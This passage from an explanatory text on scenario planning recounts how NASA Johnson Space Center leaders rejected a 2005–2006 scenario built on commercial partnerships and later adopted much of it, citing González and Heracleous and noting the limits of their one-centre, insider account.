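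Leaders may also reject a scenario that contradicts their experience. In 2005 the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a 20-year strategy, and planners wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios, many because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote their own around destinations in space. The centre later adopted much of the partnership idea, and NASA now depends on private companies for its lunar landers. González and Heracleous, whose study Chermack and colleagues summarise, credit the scenario discussions with starting that change. Their account comes from inside NASA and covers one centre, so it can't show whether the growth of private spaceflight would have changed the leaders' minds anyway.
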